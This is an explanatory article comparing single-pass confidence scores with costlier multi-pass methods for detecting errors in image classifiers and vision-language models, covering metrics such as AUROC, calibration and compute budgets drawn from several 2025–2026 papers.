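# The cost of multi-pass diagnostic methods compared with single-pass confidence scores for detecting model errors

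## Two ways to find out whether a model is wrong

Error detection is the task of deciding which of a machine-learning model's answers to trust. Average accuracy is not enough for this, because a radiologist who knows that a classifier gets 90% of scans right still does not know which scans it got wrong. A detector therefore gives each answer a score. When the score is low, the system declines to answer or hands the case to a person, which researchers call abstention. The score can come from the computation that produced the answer, which adds almost no extra work, or from running the model several more times and comparing the results, which takes several times as much computation.

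*HalluPrism* (Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A street photograph shows a traffic cone to the right of a parked car, and someone asks a model that handles both images and text whether the cone is to the left of the car. In a single run, the model answers "yes" with a high probability, say 0.93. That number doesn't show that the answer is wrong, or why.

Further runs could show what the answer depends on. If "yes" changes to "no" when the photograph is blurred, the answer depended on fine visual detail that the blur removed. If the model still answers "yes" just as confidently when the photograph is replaced with a blank canvas, the wording of the question may have been enough to produce the answer. Another run could keep the photograph but swap the relation, asking whether the cone is to the *right* of the car. A "yes" here would contradict the original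 answer and suggest that the model identifies both objects but fails to tie the relation to the picture.

None of these outcomes proves the original answer wrong. Heavy blur can also change a correct answer, and a model that answers "no" to the swapped question is consistent but wrong both times. Prakash and colleagues therefore treat the responses as records of behaviour and make no claim about what happened inside the model.

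A *pass* is one complete run of a model on one input. An image classifier evaluates its network once per pass, while a text model generates a whole answer, with one network step for each token (a word or piece of a word). In work on text models, "forward pass" often means the whole answer. Prakash and colleagues count an answer of up to 128 tokens as one forward pass, and *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also treats one generation as one forward pass.

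### Scores from a single pass

An image classifier ends in a list of raw output scores, one per class, called logits. The softmax function turns the logits $z_j$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Three common scores follow directly. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of the class the model chose. The logit margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits. Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over all the classes, so a high value signals doubt:

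$$\text{MSP} = \max_j p_j \qquad \text{margin} = z_{(1)} - z_{(2)} \qquad H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

If a classifier outputs logits of 4, 2 and 1 for the classes cone, bollard and bin, the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is therefore 0.84. The margin between the top two logits is 2, which ignores the bin. The entropy, which takes all three classes into account, is 0.52, against a maximum of 1.10 when the classes are equally likely. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) use these scores as the baseline that any image-classifier method needing more computation has to beat.

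Language models need a different formula, because they have no fixed list of answers. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, point out that such a model produces a new probability distribution at every step, so somebody has to decide how to combine them. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, but it punishes length: two tokens at 0.9 each give 0.81, and ten give 0.35. The usual remedy is to average the log-probabilities over the $N$ tokens and convert back, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

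$$c = \left(q_1 \cdot q_2 \cdots q_N\right)^{1/N}$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability the model assigned to token $i$, given the input and the preceding tokens. Both answers now score 0.9. Prakash and colleagues use this length-normalised probability as the scalar confidence for most of their data, and its reciprocal is the perplexity used in language modelling. Averaging can hide uncertainty about a single important word. Suppose the model writes a ten-token sentence about the cone, with nine tokens at 0.99 and the word "left" at 0.5. The score is 0.92, even though the truth of the sentence depends on "left". Kang and colleagues describe several refinements that give more weight to the tokens that carry the meaning.

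Another kind of score comes from a hidden-state probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activations, usually to predict whether an answer is right. Once trained, the probe adds very little computation to each answer. It needs labelled examples and access to the activations, which companies that sell models through an online interface seldom provide.

### Asking the model, and running it again

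Self-reported confidence falls between the scores that need little computation and the methods that run the model repeatedly. In one version, the prompt asks the model how sure it is on a scale from 0 to 100. In another, known as P(True), the user shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and takes the probability of the token "True" as the score. Kang and colleagues and Ou and colleagues both class these methods as single-pass because neither needs a second attempt at the original question. This is reasonable, but a follow-up question is still another run of the model, though usually a short one, and Ou and colleagues note that it adds the uncertainty of the judgement to that of the answer. A confidence number written in the model's response is available even when the provider hides all probabilities.

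Multi-pass methods compare several runs, and the families differ in what changes between one run and the next.

Methods that use *altered inputs* run the model on changed versions of the same input. Kalita and Singh study the Decision Consistency Framework, which rotates an image by two degrees, brightens it, adds noise, raises the contrast, blurs it and compresses it, each in a separate run. It then records how often the predicted class stays the same and how much the confidence changes. Prakash and colleagues apply harsher changes, such as a blank image, and keep the results as a short list of separate numbers called a perturbation-response signature. Test-time augmentation is a similar method that usually averages the predictions over the altered copies, which can improve the prediction itself.

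*Repeated sampling* gives a model the same input several times and compares the answers. The answers can differ because a language model usually picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. The method depends on this randomness, since a model set to always choose the most likely token would, in principle, repeat the same answer. If ten samples name ten different cities, the model probably cannot answer the question reliably. Semantic entropy, the best-known score of this kind, first groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" do not count as a disagreement. Some sampling scores apply to the question as a whole and not to any one answer, a distinction Kang and colleagues draw. These scores can show that the model is likely to get a question wrong, but not which of the ten answers to reject.

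The last two families change the network. *Dropout* switches off random units while a network is learning. If engineers leave it on afterwards, each run uses a slightly different network, and the spread of the outputs measures the model's uncertainty. An *ensemble* is a set of independently trained networks, so both training and running it take several times as much computation as a single network. Both methods came out of work on classifiers and smaller networks, and they are awkward to use with large language models because training even one copy is expensive.

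### How to judge a detector

The usual measure of how well a confidence score detects errors is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value of 1 means that every correct answer ranks above every wrong one.

| Answer | Confidence | Correct? |
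|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | yes |
| B | 0.93 | no |
| C | 0.88 | yes |
| D | 0.80 | yes |
| E | 0.71 | yes |
| F | 0.62 | no |

Four correct answers and two wrong ones make eight pairs. A outranks both B and F, which gives two wins. C, D and E each outrank F, which gives three more. The three losses are all to B, a confident mistake near the top of the list that outranks C, D and E. The AUROC is therefore 5/8, or 0.625 (a tie would count as half a win).

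Anyone running a system also has to choose a threshold. *Coverage* is the share of cases the system answers, and *risk* is the error rate among those. If the system answers everything, coverage is 100% and risk is 33%. A threshold of 0.70 removes F, so coverage falls to 83% and risk to 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.90 leaves only A and B, and risk rises to 50%, higher than if the system answered everything, again because of the cone.

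Averaging the risk over all six possible cut-offs gives about 0.27, while a perfect ordering of the same answers would give 0.09. Researchers report this average as the area under the risk-coverage curve, and lower is better. However, it depends on the model's accuracy as well as the quality of its confidence score, so a model that makes few errors gets a low value even with a mediocre score. AUROC is a better measure of the confidence score alone.

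Both measures require knowing which answers were correct. A classifier's answers can be compared with labels, but free text has to be judged, often by another language model, and Kang and colleagues warn that the judging model may bring its own bias.

*Calibration* is separate from ranking. A calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The usual test sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The six answers above have a mean confidence of 0.82 and an accuracy of 0.67, so the model is overconfident. Subtracting 0.15 from every score would make the two averages agree but leave all eight comparisons, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. Calibration is necessary for a rule such as "act only when the model is 95% sure", but a rule such as "send the least certain tenth to a person" needs only a good ranking.

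Temperature scaling, the standard fix for bad calibration, divides every logit by one constant, the temperature, before the softmax. This can slightly change how the MSP ranks answers, but only when there are more than two classes. Suppose one image has logits of 20, 18 and 0, and another has 3, 0 and 0. Their MSPs are 0.88 and 0.91. A temperature of 2 changes these to 0.73 and 0.69, which reverses their order. Such swaps hardly matter in practice. Kalita and Singh tested four convolutional image classifiers on four datasets, and the average AUROC of the MSP was 0.876 both before and after temperature scaling. The largest shift on any one dataset was from 0.950 to 0.951. Better calibration therefore does not show that a detector has become better at finding errors.

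### Ranking, diagnosis and correction

So far we have used scores only to put likely errors at the bottom of the list. Prakash and colleagues insist on separating that use from two others, and much of the dispute about extra passes depends on this distinction.

Diagnosis means naming the type of error, or failure family: the model reported an object that is not there, reversed a spatial relation, got an attribute wrong, or answered a question that cannot be answered from the image. If a reversed relation and an invented object can both occur at a confidence of 0.93, no rule that uses only the confidence can always tell them apart. Prakash and colleagues prove more generally that perfect diagnosis from confidence alone is possible only if each confidence value goes with exactly one outcome.

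They also prove that information about the type of an error need not help with ranking. If blurring and relation-swapping revealed perfectly which kind of mistake a wrong answer contains, but right and wrong answers with the same confidence responded alike, the extra passes would be excellent for diagnosis but useless for deciding when to abstain. The proof shows that such a case can exist, but experiments are needed to find out whether real models behave that way.

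Choosing a correction is different again. A system might tell the model to look at the image more closely, to stop relying on what is usually true, or to recheck left and right. Any such instruction can also spoil an answer that was fine. Prakash and colleagues therefore track the fix rate (the share of wrong answers that become right) and the break rate (the share of right answers that become wrong). If $a$ is the accuracy beforehand, then

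$$\text{accuracy afterwards} = a + (1-a)\cdot\text{fix rate} - a\cdot\text{break rate}$$

If a model is 80% accurate, a correction method that fixes a quarter of its errors raises accuracy by five percentage points. That gain disappears if the method also makes one in sixteen correct answers wrong. The rate at which it spoils correct answers matters more for more accurate models, because they have more correct answers to spoil.

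Researchers disagree about which of these jobs, if any, justifies the extra passes. Kalita and Singh hold that one pass is enough on ordinary, undamaged images, because its output already contains nearly everything that mild alterations could reveal about correctness. A second view is that it is enough to ask the model how likely it is to be right, since a capable model's own estimate takes little compute and requires no access to its probabilities. Those who favour repeated sampling reply that disagreement between answers exposes errors that a single answer hides. Ou and colleagues tested 21 methods on language models and found that two scores based on repeated sampling performed best overall. Prakash and colleagues defend altered inputs as a tool for diagnosis but advise against simply incorporating the results into a ranking score. The last position is to compute a single-pass score for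 every answer and run further passes only where that score is doubtful or there is reason to think it is misleading.

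## How the cost is counted and how it grows

Researchers usually measure the cost of a detector in passes, because the number of passes follows from the design of the method and is the same on any computer. It depends on how many examples there are, how many models run on them and how many passes each example needs. If dataset $d$ has $N_d$ examples and each needs $p_d$ passes, then

$$\text{total passes} = \sum_{m}\sum_{d} N_d\,p_d$$

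where the outer sum runs over the models $m$. Dividing this total by the number of answers gives the overhead factor, the cost of the method relative to the cost of simply answering. For a method that needs seven passes the factor is 7, whether a clinic checks 100 scans or a photo service checks ten million pictures. The clinic pays for 600 extra passes, though, and the photo service for 60 million.

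### A budget worked through

Prakash and colleagues ran four models on four sets of images with questions. The questions in POPE are about whether an object is in the picture, and those in VSR (Visual Spatial Reasoning) are about whether a caption describes a spatial relation correctly. HallusionBench uses visual illusions and misleading images, and VizWiz contains photographs and questions from blind and low-vision people.

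Each example needs seven passes. One produces the original answer, four use degraded images (blurred, cropped, darkened and noisy), one uses a blank canvas, and one asks the model to describe the image before it answers. VSR needs an eighth because its captions contain relations that can be reversed, such as "left of".

| Dataset | Examples per model | Passes per example | Answers alone, four models | All passes, four models |
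|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 951 | 7 | 3,804 | 26,628 |
| POPE | 9,000 | 7 | 36,000 | 252,000 |
| VizWiz | 4,319 | 7 | 17,276 | 120,932 |
| VSR | 340 | 8 | 1,360 | 10,880 |
| Total | 14,610 | | 58,440 | 410,440 |

The overhead factor is 410,440 divided by 58,440, or 7.02. POPE accounts for 61% of the passes because it is the largest dataset. VSR, the only dataset that allows the relation swap, accounts for less than 3%.

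The experiment also tested two corrections on every answer: a generic instruction to think step by step, and a correction matched to the answer's signature. These added 116,880 passes, for a total of 527,320 and an overhead factor of 9.02. A deployed system would not need both, since the generic correction was included for comparison.

Adding a fifth model would require another 102,610 passes for the diagnosis alone. Adding one more alteration for the existing four models would require 58,440. Doing both would bring the total to 586,100, which includes 14,610 passes beyond those two increases because the new model would also have to run the new alteration. Testing only whether the model stays confident without the image takes just two passes per example, or 116,880 for all four models.

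Combining families of methods multiplies the number of passes they need. Prakash and colleagues always used the model's most likely token, so one answer per input was enough. Sampling ten answers for each version of the input would take ten times as many passes, about 4.1 million.

The budget covers only the main protocol. It leaves out the self-reported confidence scores, any repeats after a server failure, and a test of weaker and stronger image alterations on 10,540 answers, which would need eight more passes per answer, or 84,320 in total. Another test measured the signature again after ruining the image, the question or the link between them. Doing this for every example would take about 1.2 million passes, three times the main budget. An experiment can therefore need many more passes than the method it studies.

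### From passes to hours

The work took 369.5 GPU-hours over about 15 days on a machine with three NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics cards. Three cards running continuously would finish that much work in about five days, while one card would need 15.4. The cards were probably idle for much of the time, or the jobs ran mostly one after another.

Dividing 369.5 hours by 527,320 passes gives about 2.5 seconds per pass. The average would be lower if those hours also cover the runs missing from the budget. At 2.5 seconds each, the original answers would take 41 hours, the extra diagnostic passes 247 hours and the two corrections 82 hours.

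Prakash and colleagues ran the model on one input at a time (a batch size of 1). Graphics cards are much more efficient when they process several inputs together. The original image, the four degraded copies and the blank canvas don't depend on one another, so they could all go through the model in one batch. A matched correction would still have to run afterwards, because the system needs the signature to choose it. Batching would reduce the hours without changing the pass count of 527,320, but Prakash and colleagues give no batched timings to show by how much. They treat the number of passes as the main figure for anyone repeating the work, because running time depends on hardware and software.

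Time can also grow faster than the number of passes, as it did for the image classifiers that Kalita and Singh tested. Their method needs $N(K+1)$ passes for $N$ images and $K$ alterations, so six alterations mean seven passes per image. If time depended only on the number of passes, the method would take seven times as long as a plain prediction. On a laptop graphics card (an RTX 4050), they measured a slowdown of 7.9 times for VGG-16, a large older network, and 15.2 times for MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones.

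Kalita and Singh don't explain the gap. It is likely due in part to the time spent preparing the altered images. Each copy has to be rotated, blurred or compressed, and then resized, before it goes into the network. This takes about the same time for every network, so it slows a fast network proportionally more. The extra time is equivalent to 0.9 passes of VGG-16 and 8.2 passes of MobileNetV2. If the preparation time is the same for both, a VGG-16 pass must take about nine times as long as a MobileNetV2 pass. That is plausible, since VGG-16 does roughly fifty times as much arithmetic per image and small networks rarely use a graphics card fully. If so, a faster way of altering the images could remove much of the slowdown without reducing the number of passes.

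Running time can also grow more slowly than the number of passes. Kalita and Singh tested ensembles whose members share one network and differ only in the final layer. With five members, the shared network, which takes most of the computation, runs once instead of the five times an ordinary ensemble needs. Only the small final calculation is repeated for each member.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

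For a model that writes text, a single pass has two stages, and different factors limit their speed. The model first reads the whole prompt, including any image, as a sequence of tokens. It can process all these tokens at once, so the speed of this stage depends mainly on how fast the graphics card can do arithmetic. The model then writes the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the card must fetch all the model's parameters from memory again, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic.

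Longer answers take longer to generate, and a rough calculation shows by how much. A model with eight billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes. An RTX A6000 can read about 768 gigabytes per second from memory, so reading the whole model once for each token takes at least 0.02 seconds. "Yes" is usually a single token. A 25-token description takes at least half a second, and an answer at the 128-token limit that Prakash and colleagues set takes about 2.7 seconds.

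Each pass counts as one, but passes differ in how much computation they need. The standard POPE prompt asks only for "Yes" or "No". The check that asks for a description first can make the model write a whole sentence before the same one-word answer, although the model may skip the description because the prompt still contains the original instruction to answer only yes or no. One correction for VSR asks the model to list the objects, describe their arrangement and then judge the caption. A correction for images that seem hard to see enlarges the picture by half in each direction, which gives 2.25 times as many pixels. This makes the reading stage longer in models that use more tokens for larger images.

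### Work that passes can share

Repeated sampling has an advantage in the reading stage because the model can read a prompt once and then write ten answers to it. As the model reads, the software stores intermediate results for each token, which the model uses when it writes. The software can reuse these results for any other request that begins with exactly the same tokens, a technique called prefix caching.

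An altered image prevents this reuse. The stored results for each token depend on all the tokens before it, so the software can reuse them only up to the first difference. Most models that handle images place the image before the question. Blurring the image changes its tokens, so the model has to process both the image and the question again, even though the question is the same.

Suppose that reading the prompt takes $R$ units of compute and writing one answer takes $W$. A single plain answer then takes $R+W$. Ten samples that share one reading of the prompt take $R+10W$, and one answer to each of ten altered images takes $10(R+W)$ in total. The table gives the overhead factors for a photograph with a one-word answer, where reading might take nine-tenths of the compute, and for a short question with a long answer, where writing might take that share.

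| Method | Short answer ($R=9$, $W=1$) | Long answer ($R=1$, $W=9$) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten samples, prompt read each time | 10 | 10 |
| Ten samples, prompt read once | 1.9 | 9.1 |
| Ten altered images | 10 | 10 |

These proportions are invented, but the pattern holds generally. Caching greatly reduces the computation needed for repeated sampling when the prompt is long and the answer short, which is typical of questions about images. It helps little when the model writes a long answer to a short question, because most of the computation goes into writing the answer.

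Some of the passes in the HalluPrism protocol could still share work. The description pass uses the original image, so the model could reuse its earlier processing of the image and process only the new text. In the short-answer case above, this would reduce the computation for the seven passes from 7 times that of a single pass to about 6.1 times. The blank canvas depends only on the image size, so in principle the model could process it once per size and reuse the result across a dataset.

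Repeated sampling is also faster when the answers run in parallel. Once the card has fetched the model's parameters from memory, it can use them to write the next token of ten answers almost as quickly as of one. On an otherwise idle machine, a user may wait only slightly longer for ten samples than for one. Batching speeds up writing answers about altered images in the same way, but reading ten different images takes ten times the arithmetic of reading one, even in a batch.

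A shorter wait does not always mean that a method uses less server capacity. A busy server already fills its batches with requests from different users, so ten samples for one person use capacity that could have served nine others. The number of passes is then a better measure of the capacity used than the waiting time, at least for answers of similar length. Anyone comparing detectors should therefore say whether "three times the cost" refers to waiting time, total computing time or the price charged by a provider. Providers usually charge by the token, and charge more for output tokens than for input tokens.

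### Costs outside the passes

Methods based on sampling also have to compare the answers. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, work on a cheaper way to estimate semantic entropy, the score that groups sampled answers by meaning. They point out that the standard method needs several answers and then a number of comparisons that grows with the square of the number of answers. Comparing every pair among $K$ answers takes

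$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

checks. Five answers make 10 pairs, ten make 45 and twenty make 190. Doubling the number of samples thus doubles the cost of writing but roughly quadruples the number of checks. The count doubles again if the method tests separately whether each answer implies the other.

Comparing each new answer with only one member of every existing group can avoid many of these checks. Ten answers need nine comparisons if they all mean the same thing but still need 45 if they all differ, so the method saves least on the questions where the model is most uncertain. Each check takes little compute because it usually runs on a much smaller model than the one that wrote the answers, although the total becomes noticeable when the answers are only a few words long.

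Generating the answers usually takes most of the compute. Ciosek and colleagues consider the ten answers per question used in the best-known work on semantic entropy too compute-intensive for many practical purposes. Their estimator needs fewer samples and does more statistics on each, including a numerical integration that takes almost no compute compared with generating another answer. It also uses the probability of each sampled answer, which the model already computes while generating it.

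Self-reported confidence takes much less computation. If the prompt asks for an answer and a confidence number together, the model writes only a few extra tokens. If a follow-up question asks for the number instead, the software can reuse cached computation from the earlier conversation, so the model processes only the new question and writes a number. Without caching, the model must process the whole conversation again, including the image, and the saving is smaller.

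Trained detectors shift much of the cost to the beginning. Researchers have to train a hidden-state probe before they can use it, and a new model needs a new probe. If preparation costs $F$, each later answer costs $o$, and the detector handles $N$ answers, the average cost per answer is

$$o + \frac{F}{N}$$

Preparation adds a lot of work per question in a test on 500 examples, but almost none in a service that answers millions of questions. Researchers who compare many models must repeat it for each one, whereas repeated sampling needs no training for a new model.

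Kalita and Singh similarly run extra passes in advance to save passes later. They run the model on the original and six altered versions of each of 1,000 calibration images, which takes 7,000 passes, and use the results to set a threshold on the logit margin. If a new image's margin exceeds the threshold, its predicted class is very unlikely to change under those alterations. Checking this takes one pass instead of seven, so the method uses fewer passes in total after about 1,170 new images. The threshold only indicates whether a prediction is stable, and a stable prediction can still be wrong.

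### Putting the methods on one scale

*HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares the costs of several methods on one language model, Gemma-2-9B. The paper's own detector uses sparse autoencoders, additional networks that convert the model's activations into a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. A small classifier then uses 100 of these features to predict whether the answer is false. The comparison also includes SAPLMA, a probe on a single layer of the model, and HaloScope, a probe on six layers. Two other methods sample more answers from the model. SelfCheckGPT checks whether these answers support the original one, and lexical similarity measures how many words they share.

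Chen and colleagues published two sets of relative costs, one with each method's settings and one in a separate efficiency analysis. In both, a plain answer has a cost of 1.

| Method | Answers generated | Cost listed with the settings | Cost in the efficiency analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| SAPLMA | 1 | 1.3 | not listed |
| HaloScope | 1 | 2.1 | not listed |
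| Sparse features, 13 layers | 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Probing all 42 layers | 1 | not listed | 7.2 |
| Lexical similarity | 5 | 5.2 | not listed |
| SelfCheckGPT | 5 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 10 | not listed | 10.0 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 10.8 | not listed |

The figures use the authors' own normalisation, without times in seconds or counts of arithmetic operations. They are useful for rough comparisons, but the two lists give different values for SelfCheckGPT with five samples, 5.0 and 6.5. The 5.0 equals the number of samples, so it probably leaves out the second model that compares the answers, while the 6.5 may include it. It is unclear from either list whether the five samples include the answer being checked. If they don't, the language model has to write six answers.

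Semantic entropy costs only 10.8 despite its 45 pairs of answers because Chen and colleagues used a small model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, then a clustering program to group the lists that were close together. This takes ten runs of the small model instead of 45 judgements about meaning. Using a larger model to judge every pair would cost more.

The table also shows that a method that needs only one pass can still have a high cost. Probing all 42 layers costs 7.2, more than drawing five samples by either estimate, because the additional networks are large. Each sparse autoencoder translates 3,584 activations into 131,072 features, which takes about 470 million multiplications per token. Thirteen of them need about 6.1 billion, around two-thirds of what the nine-billion-parameter model needs for a token. This fits the additional cost of 0.8 that Chen and colleagues assign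 to the sparse autoencoders.

The remaining 0.5 is harder to explain. The paper attributes it to the final classifier, which combines only 100 numbers and should take almost no time. The figure may come from inefficient software or time spent moving data, in which case a better implementation would lower it. Scaling the whole additional cost from 13 layers to 42 gives a total of about 5.2, well below the reported 7.2, so the published breakdown doesn't fully explain that total either.

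Preparing the detector took about eight GPU-hours. That figure excludes training the sparse autoencoders, which Chen and colleagues took from Gemma Scope, a publicly available collection for this family of models. Anyone working with a model that has no such collection would have to train them first. The figure also excludes labelling the 1,800 question-and-answer examples used for training and testing. GPT-4o checked each example, and a person then reviewed it. For a detector of this size, the human review may well cost more than the computing.

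## The case that one pass is enough

Someone who only wants to rank answers by how likely they are to be right may have little reason to run the model again. People who hold this view accept that an altered copy of an image can expose a fragile prediction, but they argue that fragile predictions usually have low confidence too, so the first pass already ranks them near the bottom.

Evidence from image classification supports this view. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared confidence scores from several research fields that had rarely tested their methods against one another. None of the published alternatives beat the plain maximum softmax probability (MSP) across a realistic range of failures. Kalita and Singh offer a mathematical explanation of why altered inputs add so little, and test it.

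### What the Decision Consistency Framework measures

The framework's six altered copies of each image differ so little from the original that the correct label should stay the same. The changes are a two-degree rotation, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, noise with a standard deviation of 1% of the pixel range, a blur over a 3×3-pixel window, and JPEG compression at quality 75. To check that the labels still held, Kalita and Singh showed 360 altered images and 60 originals, without their labels, to a model that handles both images and text. The model gave all 420 the original class.

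Each prediction then gets two numbers. Label stability $S_i$ is the share of the $K$ copies on which the classifier keeps its original answer. Confidence deviation $D_i$ is the average change in the probability of the top class:

$$S_i = \frac{n_i}{K} \qquad D_i = \frac{|c_i - c_i^{(1)}| + \cdots + |c_i - c_i^{(K)}|}{K}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of copies of image $i$ that keep the original label, $c_i$ is the MSP of the original image, and $c_i^{(k)}$ is the MSP of copy $k$. The consistency score combines the two numbers, normally with equal weight ($\alpha = 0.5$):

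$$C_i = \alpha S_i + (1-\alpha)(1 - D_i)$$

The image with logits of 4, 2 and 1 for cone, bollard and bin has an MSP of 0.84. If five copies keep the label "cone", with probabilities of 0.82, 0.86, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.71, and the compressed copy changes to "bollard" at 0.52, label stability is 5/6, or 0.83. The six changes in confidence average 0.09, so the consistency score is 0.87.

The example also shows a flaw in the framework, which is that the score can rise when the classifier is more confident in a contradictory answer. If the compressed copy had changed to "bollard" at 0.84, the top probability would have stayed the same and the score would have risen to 0.90. Kalita and Singh tried three other definitions of confidence deviation, two of which respond to a change of class.

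### Why label changes mostly follow the margin

A classifier changes its label when another class overtakes the original winner. Write $\gamma$ for the logit margin on the original image, and $\Delta_j$ for the amount by which an alteration changes the logit of class $j$. The winner $w$ starts at least $\gamma$ ahead of every rival. For a rival $r$ to catch up, the alteration has to close that gap:

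$$\gamma \le \Delta_r - \Delta_w \le |\Delta_r| + |\Delta_w|$$

For any two numbers $a$ and $b$, $(a+b)^2$ is at most $2(a^2+b^2)$. The sum on the right is therefore at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of the vector that contains just these two changes, and adding the changes for the other classes can only make the vector longer. A label can therefore change only if

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$$

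where $\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes.

In the example, the margin is 2. If compression changes the logits from 4, 2 and 1 to 2.9, 3.1 and 1, the changes are −1.1, +1.1 and 0. Their length is 1.56, so the limit is $\sqrt{2}$ times that, or 2.2, which exceeds the margin, and the label can change. If the first two logits had moved by only 0.9 each, the limit would have been 1.8, and the label could not have changed. But a large movement doesn't always change the label. Adding 1.5 to both "cone" and "bollard" gives a limit of 3.0 but leaves "cone" two points ahead.

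The inequality, which also underlies the one-pass stability threshold described earlier, holds for every classifier and every alteration. It shows that whether the label changes depends on the margin and on how the logits move. The first pass already gives the margin, so extra passes can help only if the way the logits move contains information about correctness that the original logits lack.

Kalita and Singh turn this into an exact condition. Let $z$ be the original logits. If, among images with the same logits, the movements are statistically independent of whether the prediction is right, then the stability and the confidence deviation leave the probability of a correct answer unchanged:

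$$P(\text{right} \mid z, S, D) = P(\text{right} \mid z)$$

If right and wrong predictions with the same logits change in the same way across extra passes, no score that uses those passes can have a higher AUROC than the best score computed from the original logits. They can change differently when noise or a deliberate attack has distorted the original logits.

The condition compares the extra passes with the *best possible* score from the first pass's logits, which may not be the MSP. If the MSP is a poor summary of those logits, extra passes could detect errors better than the MSP even where the condition holds.

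Kalita and Singh tested whether the movements differ on ordinary images. In each of 84 runs, they sorted 1,000 images into ten groups by margin and checked whether wrong predictions moved further than right ones within a group. The average AUROC was 0.515, and it was above 0.5 in only 37 runs, which is consistent with chance. Adding the size of the movement and the label stability to a statistical model that already used the margin raised its AUROC by 0.003.

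The test used only groups with at least five right and five wrong predictions. Groups with large margins contain few errors, so the test probably excluded many of them. A classifier that is 98% accurate makes about 20 errors in 1,000 images, most of them at small margins. The test is therefore weakest for confident mistakes, which are the ones people most want to catch. A separate analysis partly fills this gap by looking only at predictions with an MSP of at least 0.90, about 600 images per run, 15 of them misclassified. In that analysis, the margin had an AUROC of 0.773, compared with 0.692 for the consistency score and 0.508 for label stability.

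### Results on ordinary images

The main comparison covers 201 evaluations. Kalita and Singh ran each combination of model and dataset three times with different random seeds. Of the four datasets, CIFAR-10 and STL-10 contain small photographs of objects and animals, Intel-Scene contains photographs of landscapes and buildings, and OCTMNIST contains retinal scans. Many of the networks are "frozen", meaning the researchers kept weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and trained only a new final layer.

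| Models | Evaluations | MSP | Logit margin | Consistency score | Label stability | Consistency ahead of MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 | 0 of 16 configurations |
| Frozen transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 | 6 of 36 runs |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 | 3 of 42 runs |
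| Mixed set of 13 architectures | 39 | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 | 0.704 | 0 of 39 runs |
| Ensembles with a shared network | 36 | 0.851 | not listed | 0.786 | 0.678 | 0 of 36 runs |

The middle columns give AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions. In the last row, the MSP is from a single ensemble member, but the count compares consistency with the whole ensemble's MSP.

For the frozen convolutional networks, the consistency score trails the MSP by 0.057, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.043 to 0.073. When the networks could abstain, the error rate among answered images, averaged over all cut-offs, was 5.5% with the MSP and 7.1% with the consistency score. The networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 are closer to what someone would deploy than a frozen network with a briefly trained final layer. For them, the 0.057 gap shrinks to 0.016, but seven passes still gave a slightly worse ranking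 than one.

Label stability detects errors poorly, partly because six altered copies allow only seven possible values, so many images tie at a perfect score. Wrong predictions can also be very stable. On the retinal scans, one frozen network (ResNet-18) got 63% of the images right but kept its label on 91% of the altered copies. Even if every label change had involved a wrong prediction, those predictions would still have kept their label on about three-quarters of their copies.

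A weak score can still be useful if it catches errors that a better score misses, so the scores should also be tested together. Kalita and Singh fitted a model that predicts correctness from the MSP and the margin. Adding label stability raised its AUROC by 0.001, and adding both label stability and confidence deviation lowered it by 0.001. This is stronger evidence against the extra passes than the head-to-head result.

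Redesigning the score didn't improve it enough to change the result. The best alternative definition of confidence deviation raised the AUROC on the frozen convolutional networks from 0.819 to 0.833, and tuning the weight $\alpha$ gained less than 0.001. When Kalita and Singh increased the strength of all six alterations over five levels, performance worsened, with the consistency score on the fully trained networks falling from 0.903 to 0.755.

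These results come from small images, with CIFAR-10 photographs 32 pixels wide and retinal scans 28 pixels wide. A two-degree rotation left every retinal scan unchanged, so one of the six extra passes on those scans added no information. Large modern networks were tested only in frozen form. The altered images also keep everything needed for a correct answer, whereas HalluPrism uses a blank canvas. Even so, Prakash and colleagues also advise against including their altered-input results in a ranking score.

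### Averaging the copies instead of comparing them

One multi-pass score did beat the MSP. Kalita and Singh also tried test-time augmentation, averaging the classifier's confidence over mirrored copies of each image and copies shifted by two pixels. On the 14 networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, this average reached an AUROC of 0.939, against 0.920 for the MSP. When a correct prediction was paired with a wrong one, the average ranked them in the wrong order 6.1% of the time, about a quarter less often than the MSP's 8.0%. This contradicted Kalita and Singh's written prediction, made in advance, that no score of this type would beat the MSP on clean images.

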